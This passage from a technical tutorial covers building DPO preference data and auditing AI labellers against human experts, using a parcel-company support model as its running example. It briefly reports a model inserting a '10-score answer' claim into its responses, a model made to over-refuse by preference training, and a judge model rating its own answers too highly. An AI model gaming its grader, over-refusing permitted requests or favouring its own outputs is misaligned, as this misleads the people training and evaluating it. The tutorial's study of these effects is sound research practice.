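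DPO trains a model on the difference between two responses, so a flaw they share has little effect. If all three parcel replies get the customer's name wrong, the small model doesn't learn from the pairs to get names wrong. The model writing the responses therefore needn't be the strongest available. A company could use two open models of different sizes, and then the retirement of GPT-3.5 wouldn't matter and its terms of use would mostly stop being a worry. But a larger and a smaller model differ in general competence, so pairs built from their responses wouldn't teach politeness in particular.

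In a controlled experiment from the same study, researchers built responses with different numbers of bold section headings and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer those with more. Before training, the model wrote 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
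| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation moved the model toward three headings per response. DPO on pairs that differed by one heading taught it to keep adding headings until it reached 81 and nearly every word was its own heading. No chosen response in training had more than three.

This was a toy setting in which the researchers made one difference as consistent as they could. Real pairs differ in many ways at once, and those differences compete. Still, the experiment suggests that the parcel company should worry about one extra apology per reply, even though nobody there would think to.

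### When the polite reply is also longer, or more accurate

The three parcel replies already have this problem:

| Pair | Words in chosen reply | Words in rejected reply | Which reply has the right date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite over neutral | 20 | 13 | Rejected |
| Polite over rude | 20 | 12 | Neither |
| Neutral over rude | 13 | 12 | Chosen |

The longer reply is preferred in all three pairs. A small model could get them all right by learning to write more, and if thousands of emails follow the same pattern, it will partly learn to do that. The reply with the right date is preferred in one pair and rejected in another, so the pairs give no consistent signal about accuracy.

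Making only the polite reply accurate would confound politeness with accuracy. Suppose the company gives GPT-3.5 the tracking record only when it asks for the polite reply. Every chosen reply is then both warm and correct, so the pairs don't show which quality made it the preferred one. A small model that learned only the warmth would score just as well in training, but it could later give a customer whose parcel has no tracking record a warm reply with an invented date.

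The company can fix this by first deciding what every reply must convey (the parcel is in Leeds and due on Thursday), then having GPT-3.5 express it three ways within the same word limit. A polite reply doesn't have to be longer. "I'm so sorry it's late. It's at the Leeds depot, due on Thursday" has 13 words, the same as the neutral reply. I would also add some pairs in which a plain reply with the right date is preferred to a warm one with the wrong date, because otherwise the data has no case where the nicer reply is the wrong choice.

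A simple classifier can check whether this has worked. Give it only surface features of the two replies, such as the number of words, sentences, headings, bullet points and exclamation marks, and have it guess which reply is the chosen one:

$$P(y_1 \text{ is chosen}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot [f(y_1) - f(y_2)]\big)$$

Here $f(y)$ is the list of feature values for a reply, and $w$ is the list of weights the classifier learns. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a reward that depends only on length and formatting. The order of the replies should be random. The test emails must be different from the ones used to fit the weights, because the three pairs from one email share texts.

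An accuracy near 50% means that length and formatting don't predict which response is preferred. If the classifier reaches 90%, the small model can get nine pairs in ten right by learning length and formatting instead of tone. Each kind of pair needs its own test, because opposite effects can cancel out in the overall accuracy. For example, if polite and rude replies are both longer than neutral ones, the longer reply wins when polite is paired with neutral and the shorter reply wins when neutral is paired with rude, so the overall accuracy can stay near 50%.

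It's worth running the classifier again with individual words as features and reading the words with the largest weights. "Sorry" should be near the top. If "tomorrow" is there too, the company can identify its false promise without reading the replies. Xu and colleagues found a more obvious giveaway, because some of their model's responses included a statement that this was a "10-score answer". They searched for such phrases and removed the responses that contained them.

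The check covers only the features on the list, so it can't detect a habit that nobody thought to count, or traits that pass from the writing model to the tuned model with no visible trace in the text.

### Is the model's "polite" what people mean by it?

So far we have assumed that GPT-3.5 writes politely when asked. Zhao and Hawkins (2025) tested a similar assumption in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*. In each scenario, someone asks for feedback on a performance, such as a piano piece or a presentation. The speaker's true opinion of it is between zero and three hearts, and the speaker wants to be informative, kind, or both. A fourth version gives no goal. The researchers collected replies from 156 people and from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and another 156 people compared them.

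The evaluators preferred the models' replies in 66% of trials. When they chose between a model's reply written for the stated goal and one written for a different goal, they picked the matching reply 75% of the time, compared with 66% when people had written the replies. This is encouraging for labels based on the writing instruction, but in a quarter of the comparisons people preferred the reply written for the other goal. The goals overlap (being kind is part of both), so this isn't an error rate for polite and neutral replies. It does show that an instruction doesn't guarantee that readers will see the intended goal in the reply.

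The models and the people were polite in different ways. Linguists distinguish positive politeness, which uses praise and interest to build rapport, from negative politeness, which uses hedges and indirect phrasing to avoid imposing. As performances got better, both the people and the models praised more, but only the people hedged less. Zhao and Hawkins warn that listeners may mistake hedged praise for criticism.

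The equivalent in a parcel reply would be "it looks like your parcel should hopefully arrive on Thursday", when the depot is certain it will. If GPT-3.5 hedges like this whenever it's asked to be polite, training on pairs that rank polite replies above neutral ones teaches the small model to sound unsure.

The neutral responses may come out too polite. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, people whose only goal was to inform often chose "was bad" for a poor performance, while the models sometimes picked softer wording. A model that does the same when writing neutral responses would make them partly polite, which would reduce the contrast in the most useful pair.

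It's unclear why the evaluators liked the models' replies. Winning and losing replies used much the same politeness strategies, and the researchers suspect people may simply have chosen whichever sounded nicer. The researchers didn't test GPT-3.5, and feedback on a piano piece differs from a complaint about a parcel.

### Letting people correct the drafts

An older project did use GPT-3.5 for politeness, with people checking its work. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Pay Attention to Your Tone*, built PoliteRewrite, a dataset of impolite sentences from the web with polite versions. They worked in a loop:

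1. GPT-3.5, shown a few examples, rewrote a first batch of 1,000 sentences.
2. Annotators accepted each rewrite, edited it, wrote a new one or threw the sentence out.
3. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the results and had it rewrite the next batch.

Writing 100 polite versions by hand took 40 minutes. Starting from drafts by GPT-3.5 before any fine-tuning, it took 32. One round of fine-tuning cut the time to 12 minutes, and the last round cut it to 3. Most of the saving came from fine-tuning on the annotators' corrections, so a company that only prompts a model is unlikely to get a tenfold speedup.

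The dataset has 10,000 rewrites made this way and another 100,000 from the fine-tuned model that were not thoroughly reviewed. By the final round, annotators accepted about half of the drafts unchanged and improved another 20%. They discarded most of the rest because the sentences were sensitive or unsuitable for polite rewriting. If the 100,000 resemble the drafts in that round, perhaps a fifth of them need editing.

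The unreviewed rewrites were still useful. When the team trained BART, a small model, on only the reviewed rewrites, two native speakers rated its output 3.2 out of 5 on average. Adding the unreviewed rewrites to the training data raised the average to 3.9, though the test covered only 100 sentences.

PoliteRewrite contains rewrites of single sentences, not preference data. The sentences aren't replies to customers, and there is no neutral tier. The reviewed polite versions were about a fifth shorter than the originals on average, so polite text doesn't have to be longer. Rewriting can also change a message. One rewrite that an annotator accepted turned "This is the dumbest idea I have ever heard" into "I am not sure this is a good idea", which is more polite but replaces a firm opinion with a doubt. An annotator who checks only for politeness would also accept a rewrite that made a firm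 delivery date sound uncertain.

### Who should write each side

A rejected reply is more useful if it is bad in a way the small model might actually be, because rude replies are easy to reject. To get such replies, Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Lived Experience*, collected 4,455 posts from mental health forums on Reddit and had GPT-4.1 write both replies in each pair. It wrote the chosen reply by combining advice from other users' comments, and based the rejected one on a list of 11 types of harmful support drawn from psychological research, such as minimising the problem, moralising and blaming the person.

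Some of the 11 types are friendly, such as misguided positivity ("Everything happens for a reason, just stay positive"). Rejected replies like that break the link between a friendly tone and a high rank, which is what the parcel company needs. The company's own list could include false promises, apologies with no answer and refunds that its policy doesn't allow.

The researchers also kept the chosen and rejected replies superficially similar. They asked for 200 to 300 words in chosen replies and about 250 in rejected ones, and banned emojis and hashtags from both. They had first tried using downvoted comments as the rejected replies, but found that the votes were often a poor guide to relevance. They had GPT-4.1 write the rejected replies instead, and report no human check of them.

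DPO on these pairs added almost nothing. The researchers first trained three small models to imitate the chosen replies, then applied DPO. Their main measure was the share of a model's advice that matched the community's advice on similar posts. It rose from 0.47 to 0.48 for one model, stayed at 0.50 for another and fell from 0.48 to 0.47 for the third. Imitation may already have made the harmful replies so unlikely that DPO could not make them any less likely. The measure was also a poor fit for the question, because a model could become much less dismissive without its advice matching the community's more often.

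People can write the chosen responses instead. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), seven scholars spent about a year on answers that follow a framework of Islamic ethics, theology and law. They put questions to several models and marked each answer as great, acceptable or unacceptable. When a model failed, they supplied a better answer, sometimes by editing a model's draft. Of the 5,386 resulting pairs, 91% ranked an expert's answer above a model's answer that an expert had rejected. In those pairs, the rejected text was an answer a model had actually given and a person had read, unlike the rude replies or GPT-4.1's harmful ones.

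Three senior scholars then compared the trained models without knowing which was which. Imitating the expert answers helped a great deal, with the scholars preferring the new model in 51.3% of judgments and the old one in 14.4%. When the preference pairs were added, the scholars preferred the model trained with them in 28.0% of judgments and the one trained without them in 20.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. This test of the pairs was weak because they made up less than 3% of all the preference data in that training run, and the scholars agreed with one another barely more often than they would have by chance.

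Length also makes the clearer result harder to interpret. The model that imitated the experts wrote 340 words on average, up from 152, and longer answers won more often. The team argues that a full answer to a contested religious question has to be longer. That is fair, but the data can't separate the effect of thoroughness from the effect of length.

When experts write nearly all the chosen answers and models write all the rejected ones, authorship predicts the label. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this did damage while training a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the video company Bilibili to refuse unsafe requests. In one version of the preference data, the chosen response was a refusal from a human-written collection, and the rejected response was the model's own answer. In the other, the chosen response was a refusal the model wrote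 when its system prompt told it to refuse.

Training on human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other skills, while training on its own refusals had neither effect. The team thinks this is because the human refusals had high perplexity, meaning that the model gave their wording a very low probability, so training had to change the model a lot to make it prefer them.

Their example suggests another reason. For a prompt asking how to make a computer virus, the human-written refusal begins "I am sorry, but I cannot answer this question for now", which would fit any question. The model's refusal is more specific, saying that it can't give steps for creating computer viruses. This ties the refusal to the request, whereas a stock sentence that is always preferred may teach the trained model that refusing is good in general. The team gives no figures for either version,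 and the models it uses for comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiment may be older than the report.

Sencar and colleagues saw no such collapse with expert-written answers, and scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. But they had already trained their model to imitate those answers before using them in preference pairs, which would have made the wording much more probable under the model.

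If every polite reply in the parcel company's data opens with a stock sentence such as "We apologise for any inconvenience caused", the small model may attach it to everything, including a thank-you note. The company could have the small model write the polite replies and use GPT-3.5 only for the cases the small model can't handle. If it prefers GPT-3.5's writing, it should first train the small model to imitate some of those replies. Either way, before preference training begins, it can measure the per-word probability the small model gives each reply. If the chosen replies are consistently far less probable than the rejected ones, the company has the same mismatch as Bilibili's team.

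## Measuring agreement with human experts

The parcel company now has labels, some judged and some written, but it doesn't know how many of them its support manager would accept. To find out, it needs an audit set, a random sample of pairs that both GPT-3.5 and qualified people have labelled. The measured agreement depends on who those people are, what they see and what counts as a match, so the company should decide these before the people start labelling.

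### Building the audit set

The sample should come from the pairs that will go into training, after any filtering. It should be random, because the first 200 emails in a file may all date from one bad week in December. One email can give three pairs that share the same texts, so sampling one pair per email gives more information for the same work.

Agreement should be measured separately for each kind of pair. Suppose GPT-3.5 agrees with the manager on 95% of the polite-over-rude pairs, 95% of the neutral-over-rude pairs and 60% of the polite-over-neutral pairs. With equal numbers of each, overall agreement is 83%, which seems high even though the labels are poor on the polite-over-neutral pairs, the ones the small model learns most from.

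Each person should see the customer's email, the tracking record and the two replies in random order. Nobody should see the model's label, the instruction behind each reply or a colleague's answers, because someone who knows that a reply came from the "polite" prompt will find it hard to judge fairly. The order of the pairs should also differ from person to person, so that they don't all judge the same pairs when they're tired.

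At least two qualified people should label every pair, here perhaps the manager and an experienced support agent. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) has a design worth copying. The researchers chose six physicians after two pilot rounds in which candidates explained any large disagreements. The physicians then used a codebook of definitions and real examples to rate 300 answers to patients' questions, with three physicians rating each answer. At the end, they rated six answers again, which showed how consistent their own ratings were.

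People should also answer the same question that GPT-3.5 answered. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students label 720 pairs of chatbot responses, both by choosing between the two and by rating each one from 1 to 5. The choice implied by a student's ratings matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, although many of the mismatches involved a tie. If GPT-3.5 chooses between responses while the manager rates them one at a time, some of the disagreement will come from the difference in format.

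Choosing is also quicker than scoring. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers assessed legal documents. They took a median of 1.9 minutes to make a comparison and 4.7 minutes to score one document against a list of criteria. At that pace, 200 comparisons would take each person a little over six hours. Parcel replies are much shorter than legal memos, so the company can expect the work to take less time.

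The company should refine its labelling prompt on pairs other than the 200 in the audit. If it keeps rewriting the prompt until agreement on the audit pairs rises, the final figure will overstate how well GPT-3.5 agrees with the human experts. The company should also keep every individual answer from the audit, since the human labels can later help to correct the training.

### How far the experts agree with one another

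Two qualified people will disagree on some pairs, which limits how often a model can agree with them. Suppose two experts each pick the better reply 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. A model with the same accuracy and independent mistakes would also agree with each expert on 82% of pairs, and a model that made no mistakes would agree with each on only 90%.

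If two experts agree with each other on about 82% of pairs, a labeller that agrees with an expert on 82% could be as good as another expert. The same rate would be a poor result if the experts agreed with each other on 97% of pairs.

People often disagree about which response is better. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students made the same choice on 59% of response pairs (kappa 0.40) and opposite choices on 19%. On the remaining 22%, only one of the two students had a preference. The company should decide in advance how to count such ties, because that choice alone could change the agreement rate by twenty percentage points.

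Experienced professionals also disagree with each other. In *JudgmentBench*, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. The lawyers usually saw different versions of the documents, which explains some of the disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), physicians compared answers to questions from their own specialty. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five criteria and 0.09 on the fifth, ease of verification.

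When agreement between the experts is as low as 0.09, a poor score for the labeller is almost no evidence of how good the labeller is. It is better to examine the question the experts were asked. If the manager takes "better" to mean accurate and the agent takes it to mean kind, the company should split the question in two.

Agreement also depends on how much text the experts judge at once. When physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study judged single sentences instead of whole answers, their agreement on medical correctness rose from 0.74 to 0.90, but their agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32. A reader can check a fact in a single sentence but needs the whole answer to judge relevance.

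### Why 80% agreement can mean a kappa of 0.51

Suppose the company also has its experts sort 200 single replies into three tiers (good, middling and bad) and settle any differences by discussion. GPT-3.5 sorts the same replies:

| Experts' tier | GPT-3.5: good | GPT-3.5: middling | GPT-3.5: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 133 | 7 | 0 | 140 |
| Middling | 21 | 18 | 1 | 40 |
| Bad | 6 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
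| Total | 160 | 30 | 10 | 200 |

They agree on 133 + 18 + 9 = 160 replies, or 80%. But both of them call most replies good, so they would often agree by accident. The experts use the tiers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and GPT-3.5 uses them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time. If GPT-3.5 kept those proportions but assigned the tiers at random, the expected agreement would be

$$p_e = 0.70 \times 0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.15 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.595$$

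Cohen's kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, with $p_o$ as the observed agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.595}{1 - 0.595} \approx 0.51$$

GPT-3.5 therefore achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance. The table shows that it recognised 133 of the 140 good replies but only 9 of the 20 bad ones, and in 32 of the 40 disagreements it gave the higher of the two tiers. Its low recognition rate for bad replies is the main concern if the company's aim is to keep them out of the chosen side.

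When the replies in each pair are in random order, the better one comes first about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60.

Kappa can depend on how the labels are written. Suppose the company records each verdict on a polite-over-neutral pair as "polite" or "neutral" instead of "first" or "second". The model's label is then always "polite". If the experts choose the polite reply in 80% of pairs, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 80%, so kappa is 0. This result is correct, because a label that never varies can't show which polite replies are the exceptions, such as the one with the false promise.

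Different versions of kappa can give very different values on the same data. Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance would spread the labels evenly over the categories. For the table above, it would give 0.70 instead of 0.51. Kappa values from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

The 80% is also an estimate from a sample. Its 95% interval is approximately

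$$0.80 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{200}} = 0.80 \pm 0.055$$

or 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, so 800 replies would bring it down to 2.8 points. The interval for kappa is wider, at roughly 0.37 to 0.64 if we take chance agreement as known. If the company divides a 200-pair audit among the three kinds of pair, each gets about 67, and a rate of 80% on one kind has a margin of nearly 10 points. It may therefore be worth spending most of the audit on polite-over-neutral pairs, as long as the company weights the kinds correctly when it calculates an overall figure.

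### How often models match experts

Healthcare has produced the largest collection of such comparisons. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies in which a language model judged medical text. Among 13 that reported a plain rate of agreement with experts, the rate ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. The lowest was for GPT-5.2, which classified links between biomedical terms as correct, broad, narrow or unrelated. The highest was for a panel of four models that scored multiple-choice questions based on treatment guidelines.

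The median is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a match. In one of the studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching at least one expert is a very lenient standard, because when experts split on a yes-or-no question, either answer counts as a match. The parcel company should compare GPT-3.5 with each person, and then with the answer they settle on as a group.

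Chance agreement matters in real data as well. In another study in the review, agreement was 80% but kappa was 0.59, because one rating was much more common than the others. The 83% may also be too high, since only a small share of the 134 studies reported such a figure, and a team whose judge did badly has less reason to publish the result.

More worryingly, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with human annotators when checking medical concepts fell from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.24 on concepts that had been deliberately changed. The parcel company can cheaply run a similar test by changing the delivery date in some of the accurate replies and seeing whether GPT-3.5 still prefers them.

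A study of a Korean health-checkup chatbot is closer to the company's situation, because the raters were the developer's quality-assurance staff. Kim, Lee and Cheon (2026), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, had two of them choose between two answers to each of 120 questions, without knowing which system had written which answer. The two raters made the same choice on 110 questions, a kappa of 0.81.

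Four models scored the same answers. The researchers took the higher-scoring answer as each model's preference and asked the model again when the scores tied. Claude Opus 5.5 matched each rater on 90% of questions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash matched one on 84% and the other on 89%. Agreement was 78% to 80% for GPT-6 Sol and 73% to 75% for Solar Pro 4. The choice of model made a large difference, with kappas from 0.36 to 0.78, but no model agreed with the raters as well as the raters agreed with each other.

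These comparisons were fairly easy because nearly every question asked for several things at once, and one of the two systems was set up to handle only one. The raters also had no clinical training. The best model could recognise an answer that the quality-assurance staff would prefer, but nobody tested whether the preferred answers were medically sound.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied replies that GPT-5.6 had written to Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. Two clinically trained raters and two models scored 60 of the replies for how much each one soothed the person, offered another way of seeing the situation (reframing), or agreed with the person's account of what had happened and who was to blame (endorsing). Members of the public also scored the replies.

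| Raters compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two trained raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max and the trained raters' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and the trained raters' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lay raters' average and the trained raters' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Individual lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

All rows give weighted kappa except the last, which uses a related measure, the intraclass correlation.

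On endorsing, the models seem to agree with the trained raters better than those raters agree with each other. Chi and colleagues warn against this reading, because averaging two raters' scores cancels part of their individual error and makes the average easier for the models to match. To estimate this effect, we can treat kappa as an ordinary correlation $r$. A third rater as noisy as the other two should then reach about $r/\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$ against their average, which is 0.84 for soothing, 0.75 for reframing and 0.48 for endorsing.

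By this standard, the models fall short of a third trained rater on soothing, come close on reframing and do better on endorsing. The result for endorsing is uncertain, though, because with only 60 replies, the 95% interval for the trained raters' agreement of 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64. If the true value were 0.64, a third rater would be expected to reach 0.71.

The lay ratings show why an audit needs qualified people. Individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another about endorsing, and a majority of them noticed only 18 of the 30 cases that both trained raters had marked. When Chi and colleagues compared the models with the lay average rather than the trained raters, the kappas dropped to between 0.30 and 0.42, so a cheaper audit with lay raters would have made the same labels look much worse.

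### Agreeing on pairs and agreeing on rankings

Some studies compare rankings of whole systems instead of verdicts on single pairs. In June 2026, Feng and colleagues collected 1,156 comparisons from 149 US physicians, covering 620 real clinical questions. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. The three general-purpose models then judged the same answers, and the researchers compared each model's ranking of the four systems with the physicians' ranking.

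They used Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of systems:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Tau runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. Averaged over the five criteria, it was −0.200 for GPT-5.5, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Four systems make only six pairs, so swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes tau by 1/3. If there were no ties, the average taus imply that, of the 30 pairs across the five criteria, GPT-5.5 put 12 in the same order as the physicians, Claude 19 and Gemini 22. Chance would give 15. The physicians barely separated some of these pairs. On accuracy, for example, their wins minus losses came to −1.5% for Claude and −2.1% for Gemini. The models mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best.

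A ranking of systems pools hundreds of verdicts, so random mistakes largely cancel but consistent bias remains. GPT-5.5, for example, rated its own answers too highly, which moves it up the ranking however well it judges the other systems. A low tau is therefore a reason to look for bias. The parcel company can't use tau to work out how often a single label is right, which matters because training uses single labels.

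There are other reasons to treat these figures with caution. The makers of OpenEvidence, which ranked first, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although the researchers have no ties to the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only about 1% of the physicians who received the invitation finished the survey. The models judged with minimal reasoning and a short prompt, so they might agree more closely with the physicians under a better set-up.

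*JudgmentBench* shows that pooling lawyers' verdicts can bring them much closer to the intended labels. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each legal document at one of three quality levels set by its prompt, so the study directly tests labels that come from the prompt, like those for the polite, neutral and rude replies that GPT-3.5 writes. In single comparisons, the lawyers preferred the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time. When the researchers combined about 17 verdicts on each comparison, the resulting order had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended one.

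So the levels differed in ways that lawyers could recognise, but a single lawyer's verdict was a poor guide to them. Yang and colleagues had deliberately made the differences subtle. Their follow-up test also suggests that about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the higher level, beyond the 50% expected by chance, was associated with document length. Longer legal documents may be better because they can cover more exceptions, or they may only look more thorough. If they only look more thorough, an audit can't correct the bias towards length, because the experts share it.

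GPT-5.4's rankings had an average correlation of 0.375 with the lawyers' pooled rankings, compared with 0.611 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The smaller model's lead could easily be chance, because there were only 30 tasks and, with three levels to rank, swapping two neighbours cuts a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5. Neither figure suggests that these models could replace a group of lawyers.

### When several models agree

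Because experts are expensive, a company might instead ask several models and trust a label when they all agree. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether that works. The study took 50 medical conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. Four models then answered. A good answer would point out that something was missing, ask about it or express suitable doubt.

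GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged whether the answers had done so. On average, two of these models gave the same verdict 88% of the time. Two independent clinicians, who labelled 50 of the answers without seeing the models' verdicts, agreed on 74% of them (kappa 0.47). By consistency alone, the models would seem more reliable than the clinicians.

The models were also more lenient, approving between 66% and 84% of the answers, while the stricter clinician approved 52% and the other 70%. GPT-5.5 approved 17 answers that the stricter clinician rejected, and rejected one that the clinician approved. The four models unanimously approved 31 answers, of which the stricter clinician rejected eight and the other clinician five.

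The eight matter because independent mistakes would have produced far fewer. The stricter clinician rejected 24 answers in all. Of these, GPT-5.5 approved 17, Claude 16, Gemini 12 and Grok 9. If the four had made those mistakes independently, the number getting past all of them would be

$$24 \times \frac{17}{24} \times \frac{16}{24} \times \frac{12}{24} \times \frac{9}{24} \approx 2$$

The actual number was four times as high, so the models tended to miss the same problems. This is to be expected, because they learned from much the same text and their developers trained them in similar ways. Agreement among the models shows that they apply a similar standard, but checking whether that standard is right requires comparing them with people.

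The test was small, and some of its items were flawed. The deletion often cut a word in half, and 14 of the 33 prompts behind the clinicians' sample could still be answered. But the gap between the models and the human consensus was larger on the items where important clinical information was missing.

Other studies found the same pattern. Chi and colleagues' two models agreed with each other (0.75 to 0.78) more than either agreed with the trained raters. Combining the three judges in Feng and colleagues' study gave a tau of −0.067, worse than Claude or Gemini alone. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared models with 8 billion parameters or fewer by checking which response each model gave a higher probability. Kappa was mostly above 0.8 between models, but much lower between models and people.

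Disagreement among models is more useful. Of the ten answers that two or three of Afrasyab's four judges approved, the stricter clinician approved only two. A company that already runs several models can send the pairs they disagree on to a person, but it should still audit a random sample of the pairs they agree on.

### Where model labels can stand in for experts

Model labels come closest to replacing an expert's when the model has a reference to check against. In the healthcare review by Li and colleagues, a judge that checked statements in summaries of hospital stays matched experts on 89% of 13,290 statements. For the parcel company, a model can check delivery dates, refund limits and order numbers in this way if the prompt includes the record.

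A strong model can also label broad differences in quality reasonably reliably. When Claude Opus 5.5 compared more and less complete answers, its agreement with Kim and colleagues' two raters came within two points of the raters' agreement with each other, and polite-over-rude pairs should be at least as easy. The results for Solar Pro 4 show that a company can't assume every recent model is this reliable, so it has to run the audit on the one it uses.

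Agreement on tone and other social behaviour falls in between. Chi and colleagues' models did nearly as well as trained raters when they were given a definition of each behaviour and scored each one separately. The review found lower agreement, 73%, on mental-health counselling. The parcel company could reasonably let a model label whether a reply apologises or blames the customer, once an audit of a few hundred replies shows that the model applies those instructions as the manager does.

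When two competent answers were close in quality, the lawyers and physicians agreed with one another so little that one expert per pair can't establish whether a model is right. A company that needs labels for such pairs should pay several experts to judge each pair and use the majority choice. If it can't afford that, it can treat close pairs as ties and leave them out of training.

Models are least suited to replacing experts in judging what a reply leaves out, or whether it is more confident than the facts justify. Afrasyab's judges were too lenient on these points by the stricter clinician's standard. Bologna and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an older model, agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another on correctness and relevance, but not on whether an answer mentioned the risks. The physicians also agreed poorly with one another about risks, with a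 kappa of only 0.24 when they judged whole answers.

A promise of delivery tomorrow raises the same problem if the prompt lacks the tracking record. The company should leave that judgement to the support manager.

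## Testing the labels for biases

Two labellers with the same agreement rate can affect the small model very differently. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, each with a warm reply and a plain one. In 800 pairs, both replies give the right delivery date and the support manager prefers the warm one. In the other 200, the warm reply gives a delivery date that is too early and the manager prefers the plain one.

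| Labeller | Correct when both dates are right (800 pairs) | Correct when the warm reply's date is wrong (200 pairs) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reverses one label in five at random | 640 | 160 | 80% |
| B always picks the warm reply | 800 | 0 | 80% |

A model trained on A's labels can still learn that a reply with a false date loses, because the plain reply wins four times out of five when the dates differ. B's labels show no such pattern.

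More data won't rescue B. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, analyse the gradient, which is the adjustment that each training step makes to the model. With AI labels alone, their formula for its expected squared error reduces to

$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $\sigma_f^2$ is how much the gradient varies from pair to pair, and $B$ is the consistent difference between training on the AI's labels and on correct ones. Ten times as many pairs cut the second term to a tenth and leave the first alone. Labeller A's random mistakes add to this difference too, but they only weaken the average preference and don't reverse it.

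The audit set allows a first check at no extra cost. For a feature such as length, the check is to compare the labeller's error rate on pairs where the experts chose the longer reply with its error rate on pairs where they chose the shorter. If GPT-3.5 is wrong on 8 of 100 pairs in the first group and 32 of 100 in the second, it agrees with the experts 80% of the time, but most of its errors favour the longer reply. Random errors would give about 20 in each group. Real replies differ in many ways, though, so confirming that length is the cause requires pairs that differ only in length.

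### Length and formatting

Longer answers often contain more, so length is a usable clue to quality, and a labeller trained to win human approval has probably learned to rely on it. Headings and bullet points are a similar clue because they make an answer look organised. Frankel and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language-model judges favoured wordy answers. Those judges are now old, and a newer one may have a weaker or different bias, so it is more useful to measure the bias of the labeller the company plans to use.

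The test needs two replies with the same content. The neutral parcel reply has 13 words: "Your parcel is at the Leeds depot. Delivery is now due on Thursday." A longer version has 22: "Your parcel is currently at the depot in Leeds. The delivery of your parcel is now due to take place on Thursday." The longer reply is no more helpful. The company writes 200 such pairs, has the manager confirm that neither reply is better, and runs each pair in both orders to cancel position bias.

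Suppose GPT-3.5 picks the longer reply in 130 of the 200 pairs, or 65%. The formula used earlier for agreement gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 72%. A labeller with no preference for length would pick the longer reply about 100 times, give or take 14, so chance alone would very rarely produce 130.

In the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller that picks the longer of two equally good replies 65% of the time in effect adds a reward bonus of $\log(0.65/0.35)$, or 0.62, to the longer reply. When one reply is better by a reward gap of 1, an unbiased labeller would choose it 73% of the time. The biased labeller would choose it with probability $\sigma(1.62)$, or 83%, when it is the longer reply, and $\sigma(0.38)$, or 59%, when it is the shorter. If the two cases are equally common, the average is 71%. With this bias, 41% of the labels are wrong when the shorter reply is better, but overall agreement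 falls by less than two points, too small a drop for a 200-pair audit to detect reliably.

The same design works for formatting. An evaluator can put identical sentences in a paragraph and in a bulleted list, or add a bold heading to one copy, and count how often the labelling model prefers each version.

Testing on length-matched subsets takes less work, because it reuses the audit. It means measuring agreement again on only the pairs whose replies differ in length by less than 10%. A fall from 80% to 66% would suggest that the labeller had relied partly on length. But agreement could also fall because replies of similar length are closer in quality, which would make them harder for anyone to judge. If the experts agree with each other at least as often on this subset as on the full audit, the pairs aren't harder.

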